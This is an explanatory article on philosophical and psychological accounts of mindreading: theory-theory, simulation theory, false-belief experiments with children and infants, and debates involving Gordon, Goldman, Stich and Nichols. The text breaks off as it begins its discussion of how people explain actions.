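# Theory-theory, simulation theory and hybrid accounts of how people predict and explain each other's decisions

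## Predicting and explaining what people decide: the background

Mindreading is the ability to work out what someone believes, wants, feels or intends. People do it all day, mostly without noticing. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an onlooker sees a woman searching through her purse and supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there. The onlooker cannot see her desire or her belief. In discussions of mindreading, the onlooker is called the predictor and the woman is called the target.

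The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) lists three capacities at the core of mindreading. These are predicting what people will do, attributing mental states to them, and using those states to explain what they have done. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), Steve wants a banana and believes that there are none at home but some at the grocery store. Someone who attributes this desire and belief to Steve can explain why he has just left the house and predict where he is going. They can then meet him at the store, or prepare a surprise party while he is out. People also attribute mental states without explaining anything. Someone who sees a person glance at a clock will assume that the person knows the time, though there may be no action to explain.

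Few people doubt that humans can do all this. The debate is about how, and much of it concerns the step from what a person believes and wants to what that person decides.

### The picture both sides share

Philosophers call that step practical reasoning: reasoning from what one believes and wants to a decision about what to do. Theoretical reasoning, by contrast, ends in a further belief. The beliefs and desires that go into practical reasoning are propositional attitudes, meaning mental states with a content that fits in a that-clause. Steve believes that the store has bananas. (Desires fit the clause less gracefully in English, but the idea is the same: Steve desires that he have one.)

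Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, drew a simple diagram of how such states lead to action. They are critics of simulation theory, but they drew the diagram to state that theory fairly, and it favours neither side. In the diagram, a person has a large store of beliefs and a large store of desires. Some beliefs come from perception and others from inference, while some desires come from systems that monitor the body. A practical reasoning system takes beliefs and desires as input and produces a decision. Action controllers then put the necessary movements in order and carry them out.

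Suppose that someone is thirsty. Body monitoring produces a desire for a drink, and they already believe there is juice in the kitchen. The practical reasoning system combines the two to generate a new desire, the sub-goal of going to the kitchen. The person decides to get up, and the action controllers carry out the decision. If somebody else has already finished the juice, the person still goes to the kitchen, because the decision depends on what they believe.

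Stich and Nichols rightly call this account over-simplified. It leaves out almost everything about how the practical reasoning system gets from its inputs to its output, but the two sides can start their argument without settling that. They mostly need the observation that the diagram fits everyone, including people who are predicting someone else's decision. These people have working practical reasoning systems of their own, and the dispute is largely over whether they use them to make the prediction.

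### Ana and the last bus

Ana leaves work late and wants to catch the last bus. The bus company has moved the stop from Mill Street to Station Road, and nobody has told her. The predictor, who knows about the move, must predict where Ana will go.

Most adults will answer "Mill Street" at once, but how they reach that answer is a puzzle. The predictor believes that the bus leaves from Station Road, and would walk there to catch it. To predict what Ana will do, the predictor has to keep that belief out of the prediction and use Ana's outdated belief instead. The predictor then has to get from "Ana wants the last bus and believes that it leaves from Mill Street" to "Ana will go to Mill Street". This second step needs explaining even though it looks trivial, because Ana's desire and belief do not by themselves imply that she will go there. Plenty of people want things and do nothing about them,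 and Ana might decide to take a taxi.

The case can also illustrate explanation. Someone who sees Ana waiting at the Mill Street stop, which no bus now serves, may wonder why she is there and conclude that she has not heard about the move. In explaining her behavior this way, the observer also attributes to her the belief that buses still stop there.

There are three kinds of answer to the puzzle. According to theory-theory, the predictor applies a body of mostly unconscious knowledge about how mental states arise and cause behaviour. "Knowledge" is used loosely here, since Stich and Nichols, in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, allow that the information may be wrong. According to simulation theory, the predictor mainly reuses their own mental processes, including practical reasoning, as a model of Ana's. According to hybrid accounts, theory and simulation are both essential, and the question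 is which part each plays.

### Where the two ideas came from

Theory-theory and simulation theory are both older than their names. Robert Gordon, one of the founders of simulation theory, traces it to what David Hume (1739) and Adam Smith (1759) wrote about sympathy, the capacity to share another's feelings. Others trace it to the German tradition of *Verstehen* ("understanding"), whose best-known proponent was Wilhelm Dilthey, and to Theodor Lipps's 1903 account of empathy. By the middle of the twentieth century, the idea was discussed mainly in the philosophy of history, where R. G. Collingwood championed it. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, describes the disputes there as being about whether the methods that had succeeded in explaining the physical world would also suit the human one. They were not about how an ordinary person thinks when wondering why a friend is late.

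The theory side has a shorter history. Wilfrid Sellars argued in 1956 that people do not come to understand the mind by looking inward at it. In his "myth of Jones", a community can talk only about outward behaviour until one of its members, Jones, introduces the idea of inner thoughts as a hypothesis to explain what people do. Morton dates the notion of folk psychology to around the 1970s, when philosophers influenced by Sellars and W. V. Quine began to work out what would follow if everyone picked up a theory of this sort from their culture. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* credits Morton with coining the term "theory-theory" in 1980. Davies also finds an early statement of the simulation idea in Quine, who in 1960 described reporting someone's belief as a kind of dramatic performance, in which the reporter feigns the other person's state of mind and then says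 what comes naturally in it.

Psychologists took up the question separately. Fritz Heider wrote a book in 1958 on the commonsense psychology people use in dealing with one another, but a study of a chimpanzee set off the modern research. Premack and Woodruff (1978) showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old with long experience of laboratory tests, videotapes of a human actor in a cage trying to get at bananas that were out of reach. They then gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and her three errors all came on the same problem. Premack and Woodruff proposed that she had credited the actor with a purpose and with some knowledge of how to achieve it. They said that an animal that makes such inferences has a "theory of mind". They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because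 the inferences yield predictions.

Premack and Woodruff also considered that Sarah might have chosen by what they called empathy, putting herself in the actor's place and picking what she would have done there. They proposed testing this by changing the actor. If her choices stayed the same whoever was on the screen, that would favour empathy. Something close to the later dispute was therefore already in print in 1978, along with a doubt about whether the two sides are distinct. In a note, they remarked that an animal could also ask what it would do if it were a three-year-old child. To answer, it would have to know what a three-year-old knows, and they could not see how that differs from having a theory of mind.

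Their phrase stuck, but it has caused confusion because "theory of mind" now names both the ability and one account of what underlies it. A psychologist who reports that a child "has a theory of mind" often means only that the child can reason about beliefs and desires, which a simulation theorist can accept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the term inappropriate even as a name for the field, on the ground that it presupposes theory-theory. "Folk psychology" is also ambiguous. Godfrey-Smith's *Folk Psychology as a Model* uses it for the basis of the ability, whatever that turns out to be, while many other writers use it for a theory stored in the brain. "Mindreading" doesn't imply that the ability depends on a theory.

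### The false-belief task

Sarah's success did not show that she was reasoning about beliefs, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators soon pointed out. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, illustrate the problem. Suppose that one individual knows there is chocolate in a basket and sees another searching for food. The first can expect the second to look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there, without considering what the second believes. As long as the target's beliefs are true, a predictor can rely on the facts alone, so a test of mindreading needs a target whose belief is false.

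Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised a false-belief test for children in 1983. In one retelling, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. When Maxi comes back, the experimenter asks the child being tested where Maxi will look for the chocolate. Two years later, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published a simpler version for use with autistic children, which became the standard. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks where she will look for it.

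In both stories the child sees the move and the character does not. Most three-year-olds go by the facts and name the new location, but by five most go by the character's belief and name the old one. Leslie (2000) notes that the right answer depends on Sally's desire for the marble as well as her belief, since someone who did not want it would have no reason to look for it. The child is therefore predicting a decision, as in the example of Ana.

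Not every version of the false-belief task asks about a decision. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001), which pooled 178 studies, found that experimenters asked where Maxi will look, where he thinks the chocolate is, or where he will say it is. The first question requires the child to predict an action, while the second requires only attributing a belief and does not involve practical reasoning. Another common design has no change of place. The child opens a crayon box, finds candies in it, and then has to say what someone who has never looked inside will think it contains. In a variant, the child has to say what they themselves thought was in the box before it was opened.

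Wimmer and Perner also extended their stories. According to their abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces, the character next intended either to tell a friend truthfully where the object was or to deceive a rival about it, and the child had to work out where he would send each of them. To answer correctly, the child must keep the character's false belief in mind and reason from it. The character would send the friend to where the object used to be and accidentally send the rival to where it is now.

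Experimenters usually add control questions, such as where the chocolate really is and where Maxi put it, to check that the child has followed the story. Wellman and colleagues excluded from their analysis any condition in which fewer than 60% of the children got these right. Control questions do not remove every other source of difficulty. Bloom and German point out that a child has to follow two characters, see that Sally could not have witnessed the switch, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. A child might fail on any of these counts and still understand belief, so Bloom and German conclude that passing the task is informative but failing it often is not.

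The task is also limited as a test between the accounts of mindreading, because a correct answer about Maxi does not show whether the child used a theory or a simulation. According to Davies, the psychologist Paul Harris, who defends simulation, observed that researchers introduced false beliefs so that nobody could pass by a very crude form of simulation, in which the predictor assumes that the target sees everything exactly as the predictor does. A child could still pass by using either a theory or a simulation that adjusts for what the target does not know.

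### The debate since 1986

The current debate began in 1986, when Jane Heal published "Replication and Functionalism" and Gordon published "Folk Psychology as Simulation". Both attacked the assumption, nearly orthodox by then, that everyday mindreading relies on a theory. Alvin Goldman joined them in 1989 and became the best-known defender of the simulation view.

Stich and Nichols rejected simulation theory, but they thought it would have two important consequences if it were true. First, cognitive scientists usually explain an ability, such as telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, by supposing that people unconsciously consult a store of information about the subject. If simulation theory is true, that strategy fails for predicting and explaining decisions, one of the most important abilities people have, and researchers could no longer take it for granted elsewhere. Second,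 simulation theory would undermine an argument for eliminativism, the view that beliefs and desires do not exist. Eliminativists argue that beliefs and desires are posits of folk psychology, that folk psychology is a radically false theory, and that its posits should be rejected, as witches and phlogiston were. If everyday mindreading does not rest on a theory, there is no theory to be false, and the argument loses its main premise.

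The debate between theory-theory and simulation theory drew on experiments from the start, because Gordon discussed the false-belief findings in his 1986 paper and developmental psychologists took notice. The older debates over *Verstehen* had relied almost entirely on argument. Harris defended simulation. Alison Gopnik, who holds that children build their understanding of minds much as scientists build theories, argued against it, as did Perner, the co-inventor of the Maxi story. Perner has since defended a hybrid account.

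## Theory-theory: prediction from knowledge of how minds work

Theory-theorists hold that someone who predicts what Ana will do uses stored information about minds in general. According to Stich and Nichols, on all versions of the view, people use such information most of the time when they predict behaviour, explain it, or describe someone as believing or wanting something.

Stich and Nichols count theory-theory as true only if the information behind mindreading is separate from the practical reasoning system, which the predictor uses to make their own decisions. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, pointed out to them that this system may itself work by consulting a theory of how to choose. Someone who predicted Ana's decision by running the system on her beliefs and desires would then be both simulating her and using a theory. Stich and Nichols concede that simulation theory would be correct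 in that case.

### What may count as a theory

The philosophers who developed the idea of folk psychology in the 1970s had an explicit theory in mind. Morton reports an overwhelming consensus that people have no folk-psychological theory that adults could put into ordinary language and teach to children.

Most theory-theorists therefore think this knowledge is tacit, meaning that the predictor's brain contains rules or sentence-like principles that the predictor cannot report. Fodor set out this kind of explanation in 1968.

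People might store information in forms other than rules and sentences. One is a mental model, an inner representation of a situation that a person can alter to see what would follow. Another is a connectionist network, a system of many simple linked units that learns by adjusting the strength of the links. Such a network can hold a great deal of information even if nobody can find a sentence or rule in it. Godfrey-Smith and Heidi Maibom propose another kind of model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that folk psychology resembles the models scientists build, which are families of hypothetical structures made from a common stock of elements. In folk psychology, these elements include beliefs, desires, emotions and actions. A person can combine them in one way to predict what Fred will do when he finds the café closed, and in another to explain why he went there.

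Stich and Nichols count any stored body of information about a subject as a theory, because they are arguing about whether people use their own decision-making as a model of other people's. If a network produces the predictions, theory-theory in the narrow sense of rules and sentences is false. That doesn't support simulation theory, however, since the predictor still isn't using their own decision-making as a model. Nichols and Stich later proposed clearer terms, which Morton adopts. On an information-rich account, articulated principles guide people's predictions, even if only unconsciously, while on an information-poor account, people rely on routines that embody no assumptions about how one state of mind leads to another.

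The wide sense of "theory" makes it hard to say what would count as evidence against theory-theory. If the information can take any form and may also be wrong, some version of theory-theory will fit almost any pattern of success and error.

### The prediction about Ana, line by line

Theory-theorists seldom write out their principles, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples. According to the "law of sight", if an object is in front of a person whose eyes are directed at it and working properly, and conditions are good, then, other things being equal, the person sees it. According to the "law of the practical syllogism", if a person wants some outcome and believes that a certain action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, the person will decide to perform that action.

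Ana's case also requires the principle that someone who sees that something is so will, other things being equal, come to believe it. "Other things being equal" allows for exceptions such as a feverish person who distrusts their own eyes. If we also suppose that Ana has caught the last bus at Mill Street many times, the predictor can reason as follows.

1. Ana has seen the last bus leave from Mill Street.
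2. Someone who sees that something is so comes to believe it, other things being equal.
3. So Ana came to believe that the last bus leaves from Mill Street.
4. People keep a belief until they learn something that tells against it, other things being equal.
5. Nobody has told Ana about the move, and she has seen no notice of it.
6. So Ana still believes that the last bus leaves from Mill Street.
7. So Ana believes that she will catch the last bus by going to Mill Street.
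8. Ana wants to catch the last bus.
9. Someone who wants an outcome, and believes that an action will bring it about, decides to perform that action, other things being equal.
10. So, other things being equal, Ana will decide to go to Mill Street.

The list doesn't include the predictor's own belief that the bus leaves from Station Road. Every premise is about either Ana or people in general, so theory-theorists can easily explain how adults keep their own beliefs out of such predictions, but they have more trouble explaining why people sometimes fail to do so.

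Line 7 follows from line 6 only if Ana also believes that she can reach Mill Street in time and puts the two beliefs together. The predictor therefore needs a principle about how people reason. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, offers one: anyone who believes that *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, will also believe that *q*, barring confusion or distraction.

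Churchland thought that laws like this one make folk psychology a theory in the same sense as physics, and he compared them with Newton's second law: for any object *x* and any numbers *f* and *m*, if *x* has mass *m* and a net force *f* acts on it, then *x* accelerates at *f*/*m*. The law covers countless cases because it relates numbers without specifying which ones. Laws of folk psychology do the same with propositions. For any person *x* and any proposition *p*, if *x* fears that *p*, then *x* wants *p* to be false. The parallel is good, but it shows only that someone could write folk psychology down as a theory. Physicists can write down laws for the orbit of a planet, which has no knowledge of them. Theory-theorists need the further claim that people use laws of folk psychology when they think about each other.

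A predictor could also reach the answer about Ana with less reasoning. The philosopher Daniel Hutto suspects that someone who expects a driver to stop at a red light is relying only on the generalisation that most drivers do, without considering the driver's beliefs and desires. "People go to their usual stop" would work equally well for Ana. That generalisation fails if a colleague told her about the move an hour ago. A predictor who knows this but relies only on the generalisation will still expect her to go to Mill Street, while one who reasons through the ten lines will see that line 5 is now false.

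### Where the knowledge comes from

Theory-theorists disagree sharply about how people come by these principles. Gopnik and the psychologist Henry Wellman hold that children work them out as scientists do, by collecting evidence, forming hypotheses and revising them. Gopnik (1996) defends this comparison, arguing that the similarities between children and scientists matter and the differences do not. *Theory Theory To The Max*, a critical discussion, quotes one of the bolder statements of the view, in which Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff describe everyday adult thinking as the theory most people hold once they are "too old and stupid to do more theorizing".

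Gopnik's evidence is a pattern that she finds both in children and, drawing on Thomas Kuhn, in the history of science. Scientists first dismiss an observation that doesn't fit their theory as noise. If it persists, they patch the theory. When the patches pile up, someone proposes a new theory, which people apply at first only to the most stubborn cases and later to everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether science always develops like this. In geology, for example, two rival programmes, vulcanism and neptunism, merged into one accepted view.

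For a long time, researchers who held the child-scientist view could also describe children's successive theories but had no computational account of the process that produced them, as Gopnik (2021) acknowledges in *Causal Models and Cognitive Development*. In *Reconstructing constructivism*, Gopnik and Wellman propose Bayesian learning as this process. A child holds several hypotheses about what causes what and adjusts its confidence in each as evidence comes in.

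Peter Carruthers objects instead that if children were isolated scientists, they should arrive at different theories and at different ages, as adult scientists do, yet most children seem to reach the same theory on much the same schedule. Goldman used a similar point against theory-theory as a whole. Stich and Nichols answered that children in one community also end up with much the same grammar, although each has heard different sentences, and that this doesn't show they have no grammar. They suggested that natural selection helps by providing either innate knowledge of minds or learning mechanisms specialized for acquiring it. This answer preserves theory-theory but gives up the idea that children learn about minds in the way they might later learn chemistry.

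Carruthers, Leslie and Brian Scholl go further in that direction. They hold that the core of folk psychology matures in an innate module, a mental mechanism that deals with one subject and has little access to the rest of what the person knows. Experience may trigger and tune the module without supplying its basic concepts. Leslie argues that people do form theories about minds, such as opinions about what makes a belief false, but need the concept of belief first. Leslie also sees little use in insisting that a child's understanding of minds is a theory like a scientist's.

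Scholl and Leslie use an argument familiar from linguistics to conclude that much of the knowledge behind mindreading is innate. Five-year-olds are competent mindreaders, they argue, and could not have learned so much so quickly from their surroundings. This second premise is hard to check because nobody has measured how much knowledge mindreading requires or how much a child's surroundings provide. If Hutto is right that simple generalisations often suffice, mindreading requires less knowledge than nativists assume. Children's surroundings may also provide more than they assume. Kim Sterelny argues that parents arrange a child's world in ways that make minds easier to learn about, and Hutto points to stories, which often show how characters' situations, thoughts and actions connect.

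### What children understand, and when

The evidence cited most often in this dispute is the change in children's performance on false-belief tasks. In the first study, no child between three and four answered correctly about Maxi. In the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues, which covered 591 conditions, the change comes some time after the fourth birthday. Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, describes how the finding split the field. Empiricists such as Gopnik and Wellman think the change marks the point at which children acquire the concept of belief. Nativists think that younger children already have the concept and fail for other reasons. One nativist proposal, set out in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?* (2016), is that a selection process chooses among candidate beliefs to attribute. By default it picks the child's own belief, and young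 children cannot inhibit this default. Gordon thought the errors favoured simulation.

Children learn to understand false belief as one step in a longer sequence. In studies of more than 500 preschool children in the United States, Canada, Australia and Germany, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, 80% of the children followed the same order. They understood first that people can want different things, then that people can hold different beliefs, then that someone can fail to know a fact, then that someone can hold a false belief, and last that someone can hide what they feel. Chinese and Iranian children reverse the second and third steps, understanding ignorance before differing beliefs. This is some evidence that what children hear and see shapes the order of learning. It counts against a timetable fixed by maturation alone, but does not refute nativists who allow experience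 to tune a module. Learning also continues after age five. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill report that older children who pass the false-belief task still have trouble with how people acquire beliefs and how beliefs interact with desires.

Nativists gained ground in 2005, when Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that fifteen-month-old infants seemed to understand false belief. Without asking any questions, they showed infants an actor reaching for a toy that had been moved without her knowledge. They measured how long the infants looked, assuming that infants look longer at what they do not expect. The infants looked longer when the actor reached for the toy where it really was, as if they had expected her to act on her outdated belief. Two years later, Southgate, Senju and Csibra, in *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year-Olds*, used an eye-tracker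 to record where 25-month-olds looked before an actor moved. The children looked to the correct place even when only a false belief could explain what the actor would do.

Taken at face value, these results are puzzling, because the same children would go on to fail the spoken task for another year or more. Baillargeon and her colleagues answer that children have one set of concepts from infancy and that the spoken task also taxes memory, language and self-control. Apperly and Butterfill instead propose an early, fast system that tracks something simpler than belief and a later system that handles beliefs themselves.

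The infant results have since come into doubt. Several teams failed to reproduce belief-based looking in toddlers, and some failed with adults. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, a study by many laboratories, then tested a more basic ability. It examined whether people look ahead differently depending on whether an agent knows something or is ignorant of it. The 703 adults clearly did. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference, although toddlers in pilot studies had anticipated simple goal-directed actions. The study leaves open whether the toddlers lacked the ability or the test failed to bring it out. But false belief is harder to track than ignorance, so the result makes it riskier to rely on the 2007 study.

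Other methods still give positive results. In *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022), toddlers watched two agents who each opened a box for someone who wanted a particular toy. If the agents had seen the toys move, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box with the wanted toy inside. If the agents had not seen the move, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box where the toy used to be. That agent meant well but had outdated information. Toddlers may therefore understand something about false belief well before they can talk about it, but the evidence is too mixed for nativists to rely on heavily. Nativists also do not strictly need infants to pass false-belief tests, because an innate module could mature at four.

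### Exceptions and competing motives

Every principle in the derivation has an "other things being equal" clause, and critics of theory-theory say that these clauses leave out most of what a person would need to know to make the prediction. Goldman complained in 1989 that philosophers had produced few examples of folk-psychological laws, and that these were usually vague or inaccurate. He asked why the laws are so hard to state if people apply them all day long.

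The law of the practical syllogism does not cover conflicts of motive. Suppose that Ana also wants to get home quickly and believes that a taxi is the quickest way. By the law, her desire for the bus leads to a decision to go to Mill Street, and her desire to be home soon leads to a decision to call a taxi. But the law holds only when other things are equal, and each desire makes them unequal for the other, so the predictor cannot draw either conclusion. Churchland's version has the same gap, since it holds only "barring conflicting desires or preferred strategies". Adding that people act on their strongest desire would not help much, because sometimes they don't. Morton's main reason for rejecting an explicit theory is that nobody can write one detailed enough to settle when ordinary people expect a stronger motive to overrule a weaker one.

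Stich and Nichols reply by appealing to tacit knowledge. By then, linguists had spent three decades trying to state the rules behind speakers' judgements of grammar and still lacked a good grammar for any language, yet nobody concludes that speakers have no such knowledge. People also predict how a thrown ball will move without being able to state the principles they use. If a network stores the information, there may be no list of principles to write down.

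This seems to answer Goldman's question, since people's failure to state a theory is poor evidence that they lack one. But it does not explain how the tacit theory settles Ana's choice between the bus and the taxi. The grammar analogy is also weaker than it looks. We infer that speakers have stored knowledge of grammar because, as Stich and Nichols themselves stress, no other explanation is available. There is another possible explanation of how people predict decisions, because they could use their own practical reasoning system, which resolves conflicts of motive every day.

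Morton adds a problem about the number of options. Someone wants a small cup of coffee and has the coins for a machine that sells only large ones. She could buy a large cup and drink half, wait for another customer and buy half of theirs, or sell half of her own. All of these make sense given her beliefs and desires, and the list could go on indefinitely, yet most people feel sure which lines of thought she is likely to follow. A theory that only linked beliefs and desires to sensible actions would leave the predictor with far too many answers. Morton's explanation is that people expect others to reason in the way that seems natural to themselves, which is already close to simulation. Maibom thinks a model copes better than a list of laws because the predictor can adjust it using what they know about the case. That is plausible, but the predictor would still need a source for the knowledge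 about coffee machines and strangers.

### If folk psychology could be false

Churchland, the best-known eliminativist, accepted that folk psychology is a theory and concluded that it might be a bad one. He argued that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or learning. He also argued that it has hardly improved since Sophocles, and that people now apply it to fewer things than when they explained the wind and the sea by attributing moods to them. Finally, he thought it fits poorly with neuroscience and the rest of biology.

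The first charge is weaker than it sounds, because a theory can leave a subject unexplained without being wrong about anything else. Churchland grants that the failures do not yet prove folk psychology false, though he thinks they show it to be superficial. The weight of the second charge depends on where the theory comes from. If it matures in a module, we shouldn't expect it to advance as a science does, and its stagnation is weak evidence about whether it is true. The stagnation is harder to explain on the child-scientist view, because if children revise their theories in response to evidence, we might expect them to have improved on the Greeks by now. Defenders of folk psychology, including Fodor, argue that people constantly use it to predict one another and usually succeed. Churchland acknowledges this success but suspects that much of it comes from applying the theory selectively and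 forcing interpretations to fit.

Beliefs and desires could exist even if folk psychology is false, just as stars exist even though people have held false theories about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there may also be reasons to believe in beliefs that do not depend on folk psychology.

"Folk psychology" is also ambiguous. It may mean the information that guides mindreading in the brain, or it may mean, as it did for David Lewis, the platitudes about the mind that everyone knows, such as that people in pain try to make it stop. Lewis held that words like "belief" and "pain" get their meaning from their place in those platitudes. The simulation theorists' reply to eliminativism, that there is no theory to be false, works only if "folk psychology" has the first meaning. People could predict one another entirely by simulation and still share platitudes about belief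 and desire, which an eliminativist could still argue are false.

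## Simulation theory: prediction by using one's own decision-making

Simulation theorists think people can predict Ana's decision without a set of principles about how people decide, because predictors make decisions themselves. Gordon and Goldman proposed that predictors apply their own practical reasoning system to the other person's problem.

Stich and Nichols explain the idea with an aeroplane. An engineer can predict how a new plane will behave at a certain speed by calculating from aerodynamic theory or by testing a model in a wind tunnel. Merely imagining the model in the tunnel would require the engineer to know a good deal about planes already, because there would be no real model to watch. Imagining a person is different because the predictor has a human mind and can run it to see what happens.

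### The off-line mechanism

When people decide for themselves, their beliefs and desires go into the practical reasoning system, and the resulting decision goes to the action controllers. To predict someone else's decision, a predictor changes both what goes into the system and where the resulting decision goes.

1. The predictor disconnects the practical reasoning system from the action controllers, so that it runs off-line.
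2. The predictor feeds the system pretend beliefs and pretend desires, which the target has and the predictor may not.
3. The system works on these inputs as it would on real ones and produces a decision.
4. The predictor does not act on the decision, but takes it as a prediction of what the target will decide.

All this may happen unconsciously, and the predictor may be aware only of the prediction.

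Gordon began with people's predictions about themselves. Someone imagines hearing footsteps in the basement and asks, "What shall I do now?" The footsteps are imagined, but the person's belief that such a noise would be unlikely without an intruder and their dread of intruders are real, and both shape the answer. Predicting another person works the same way, except that the predictor also has to adjust for relevant differences between the two of them.

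According to Goldman, a prediction made by simulation will be right if the predictor starts from the same states as the target, or relevantly similar ones, and the same kind of process operates on them. The predictor doesn't need to know how the process works. Predictors whose minds work like the target's will follow whatever unwritten rules the target follows in weighing one desire against another.

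Gordon argued that simulation theory is much simpler than theory-theory, because theory-theorists have to suppose that people also store a set of generalisations that mirrors the way they already make decisions. Stich and Nichols reply that simulation needs an extra mechanism to disconnect the practical reasoning system, supply it with pretend inputs and interpret its output as a fact about someone else. They argue that theory-theory needs no new mechanism, because people must already have a way of applying stored information in order to predict how a thrown ball will move. Stich and Nichols admit that this comparison is "a bit fast and loose", but they are probably right that neither side can claim much advantage until someone builds working models of both.

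People's experience sometimes seems to support simulation theory. Gordon mentions chess players who say that they picture the board from the opponent's side and then decide what to do. But vivid imagining does not show that a person is running a process off-line. Most people count the windows in their house by imagining that they are walking from room to room, and they can do this only because they have stored information about the house. People also make many predictions without imagining anything. Goldman answers that simulation can be nearly automatic, and that predictors often rely on generalisations that they first learned by simulating. Theory-theorists can hardly object to unconscious simulation, since the theory they attribute to people is also unconscious. Goldman concedes more with his second answer, because someone who applies a learned generalisation is not simulating at that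 moment.

### Simulating Ana

The predictor knows that the last bus now leaves from Station Road. To simulate Ana, the predictor gives their own practical reasoning system a pretend desire to catch the last bus and a pretend belief that it leaves from Mill Street. The system produces a decision to go to Mill Street. The predictor doesn't act on this decision, but expects Ana to go there.

The theory-theorist's derivation consisted entirely of statements about Ana or about people in general. In the simulation, the predictor reasons about buses and streets, and thinks about Ana only when attributing the decision to her.

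This means that the predictor's own knowledge can distort the prediction. The practical reasoning system would normally use the predictor's real belief that the bus leaves from Station Road. If that belief gets into the simulation, the system may produce a decision to go to Station Road, and the predictor will expect Ana to be waiting at a stop she has never heard of. The predictor therefore has to quarantine this belief, along with anything else that implies the stop has moved, such as a memory of seeing the new one. The predictor's own desires may need quarantining too. Someone who is in no hurry to get home must not let that affect what they expect Ana to do.

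But the predictor cannot quarantine everything. The simulation still needs the predictor's knowledge of the way to Mill Street, how long the walk takes, and the fact that buses don't wait for people who are late. In *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, Gordon favors keeping one's own beliefs and desires by default and changing them as needed, and in Ana's case one change may be enough. Gordon rejects two alternatives. One is to suspend all of one's own beliefs and desires and start from a blank slate, but someone who sees a puddle in another person's path and expects them to step around it is sensibly relying on their own view of the puddle and their own dislike of wet feet. The other is to keep them all and add nothing, which would leave predictors stuck with their own outlook.

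The predictor still needs a way to work out which belief to change. Goldman suggests that people consider what the target has been in a position to perceive, and attribute the beliefs they themselves would have formed in that position. The predictor might imagine never having heard about the move and find that Mill Street is still the obvious place to go. But the predictor could equally well reason that people keep their old beliefs until they learn otherwise, which is a step in the theory-theorist's derivation. The off-line mechanism explains how a predictor gets from Ana's beliefs and desires to her decision, but not how the predictor works out what those beliefs and desires are, which could involve a theory.

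Simulation has an advantage when motives conflict, because the predictor can use their own practical reasoning system to predict whether Ana will take the bus or a taxi, which the law of the practical syllogism left open. Gordon asks whether a runner in a hundred-metre race will go around a puddle on the track or straight through it. He knows of no general rule that answers this question, and settles it by considering the competing desires and details such as whether the race is only for practice. The method works only if the pretend desires have the right strengths. A thrifty predictor who forgets to adjust for Ana's looser attitude to money will wrongly predict that she takes the bus.

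### Mr Crane and Mr Tees

One of the cases most often cited in favour of simulation concerns a feeling rather than a decision. Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, told students about two men who share a limousine to the airport to catch different flights scheduled for the same time. Traffic delays them, and they arrive thirty minutes after the departure time. Mr Crane learns that his flight left on time, and Mr Tees learns that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Asked who would be more upset, 96% of the students chose Mr Tees.

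Both men have lost the same thing and had expected to miss their flights, so Mr Tees has no more reason to be disappointed than the other man. Kahneman and Tversky explain the difference by how easily each man can imagine having caught his plane. It is much easier to imagine saving five minutes than thirty.

Goldman used the case as evidence for simulation. It seems unlikely that the students had a theory about how upset travellers are when they miss planes by different margins. More plausibly, they imagined themselves in each man's place and noticed which felt worse.

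The 96% figure shows that the students agreed with one another, but not how they reached their answer or whether they were right about real travellers. A theory-theorist could reply that everyone knows near misses hurt more. Another of Kahneman and Tversky's stories makes this kind of reply harder. In it, a Mr Jones dies when a truck hits his car at a junction, and students completed the "If only..." thoughts of his family and friends. In one version, Mr Jones leaves work at the usual time but drives home by an unusual route. In the other, he leaves early and takes his usual route. Of about 60 students in each group, 33 changed the route when it was unusual and only 8 when it was usual. Nobody wrote that he would have lived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier, though this was true.

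To predict these thoughts from a theory, people would need the rule that others mentally undo what was unusual and leave arbitrary timings alone. They would not need this rule if they consulted their own sense of regret. This gives Goldman's view some support, though tacit theories may contain odd rules too.

People's answers about Mr Tees may support simulation theory, but the name "simulation heuristic" does not, because Kahneman and Tversky meant simulation in a broader sense. They thought it could also be used to estimate the consequences of a civil war in Saudi Arabia, which nobody can do simply by running their own mind off-line. Goldman cited their work in 1989 as a sign that cognitive scientists were coming to accept mental simulation, but Stich and Nichols object that a mental model of this kind is a store of information, and hence a theory in their wide sense.

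### Explaining what someone has done

Someone who wants to explain an action already knows the decision and needs to find the beliefs and desires behind it. Gordon and Goldman propose that people guess a belief and a desire, try them out in their own off-line decision-making system, and see whether it produces a decision to do what the other person did. Gordon calls this "hypothetico-practical" inference, after the method by which scientists deduce consequences from a hypothesis and check them.

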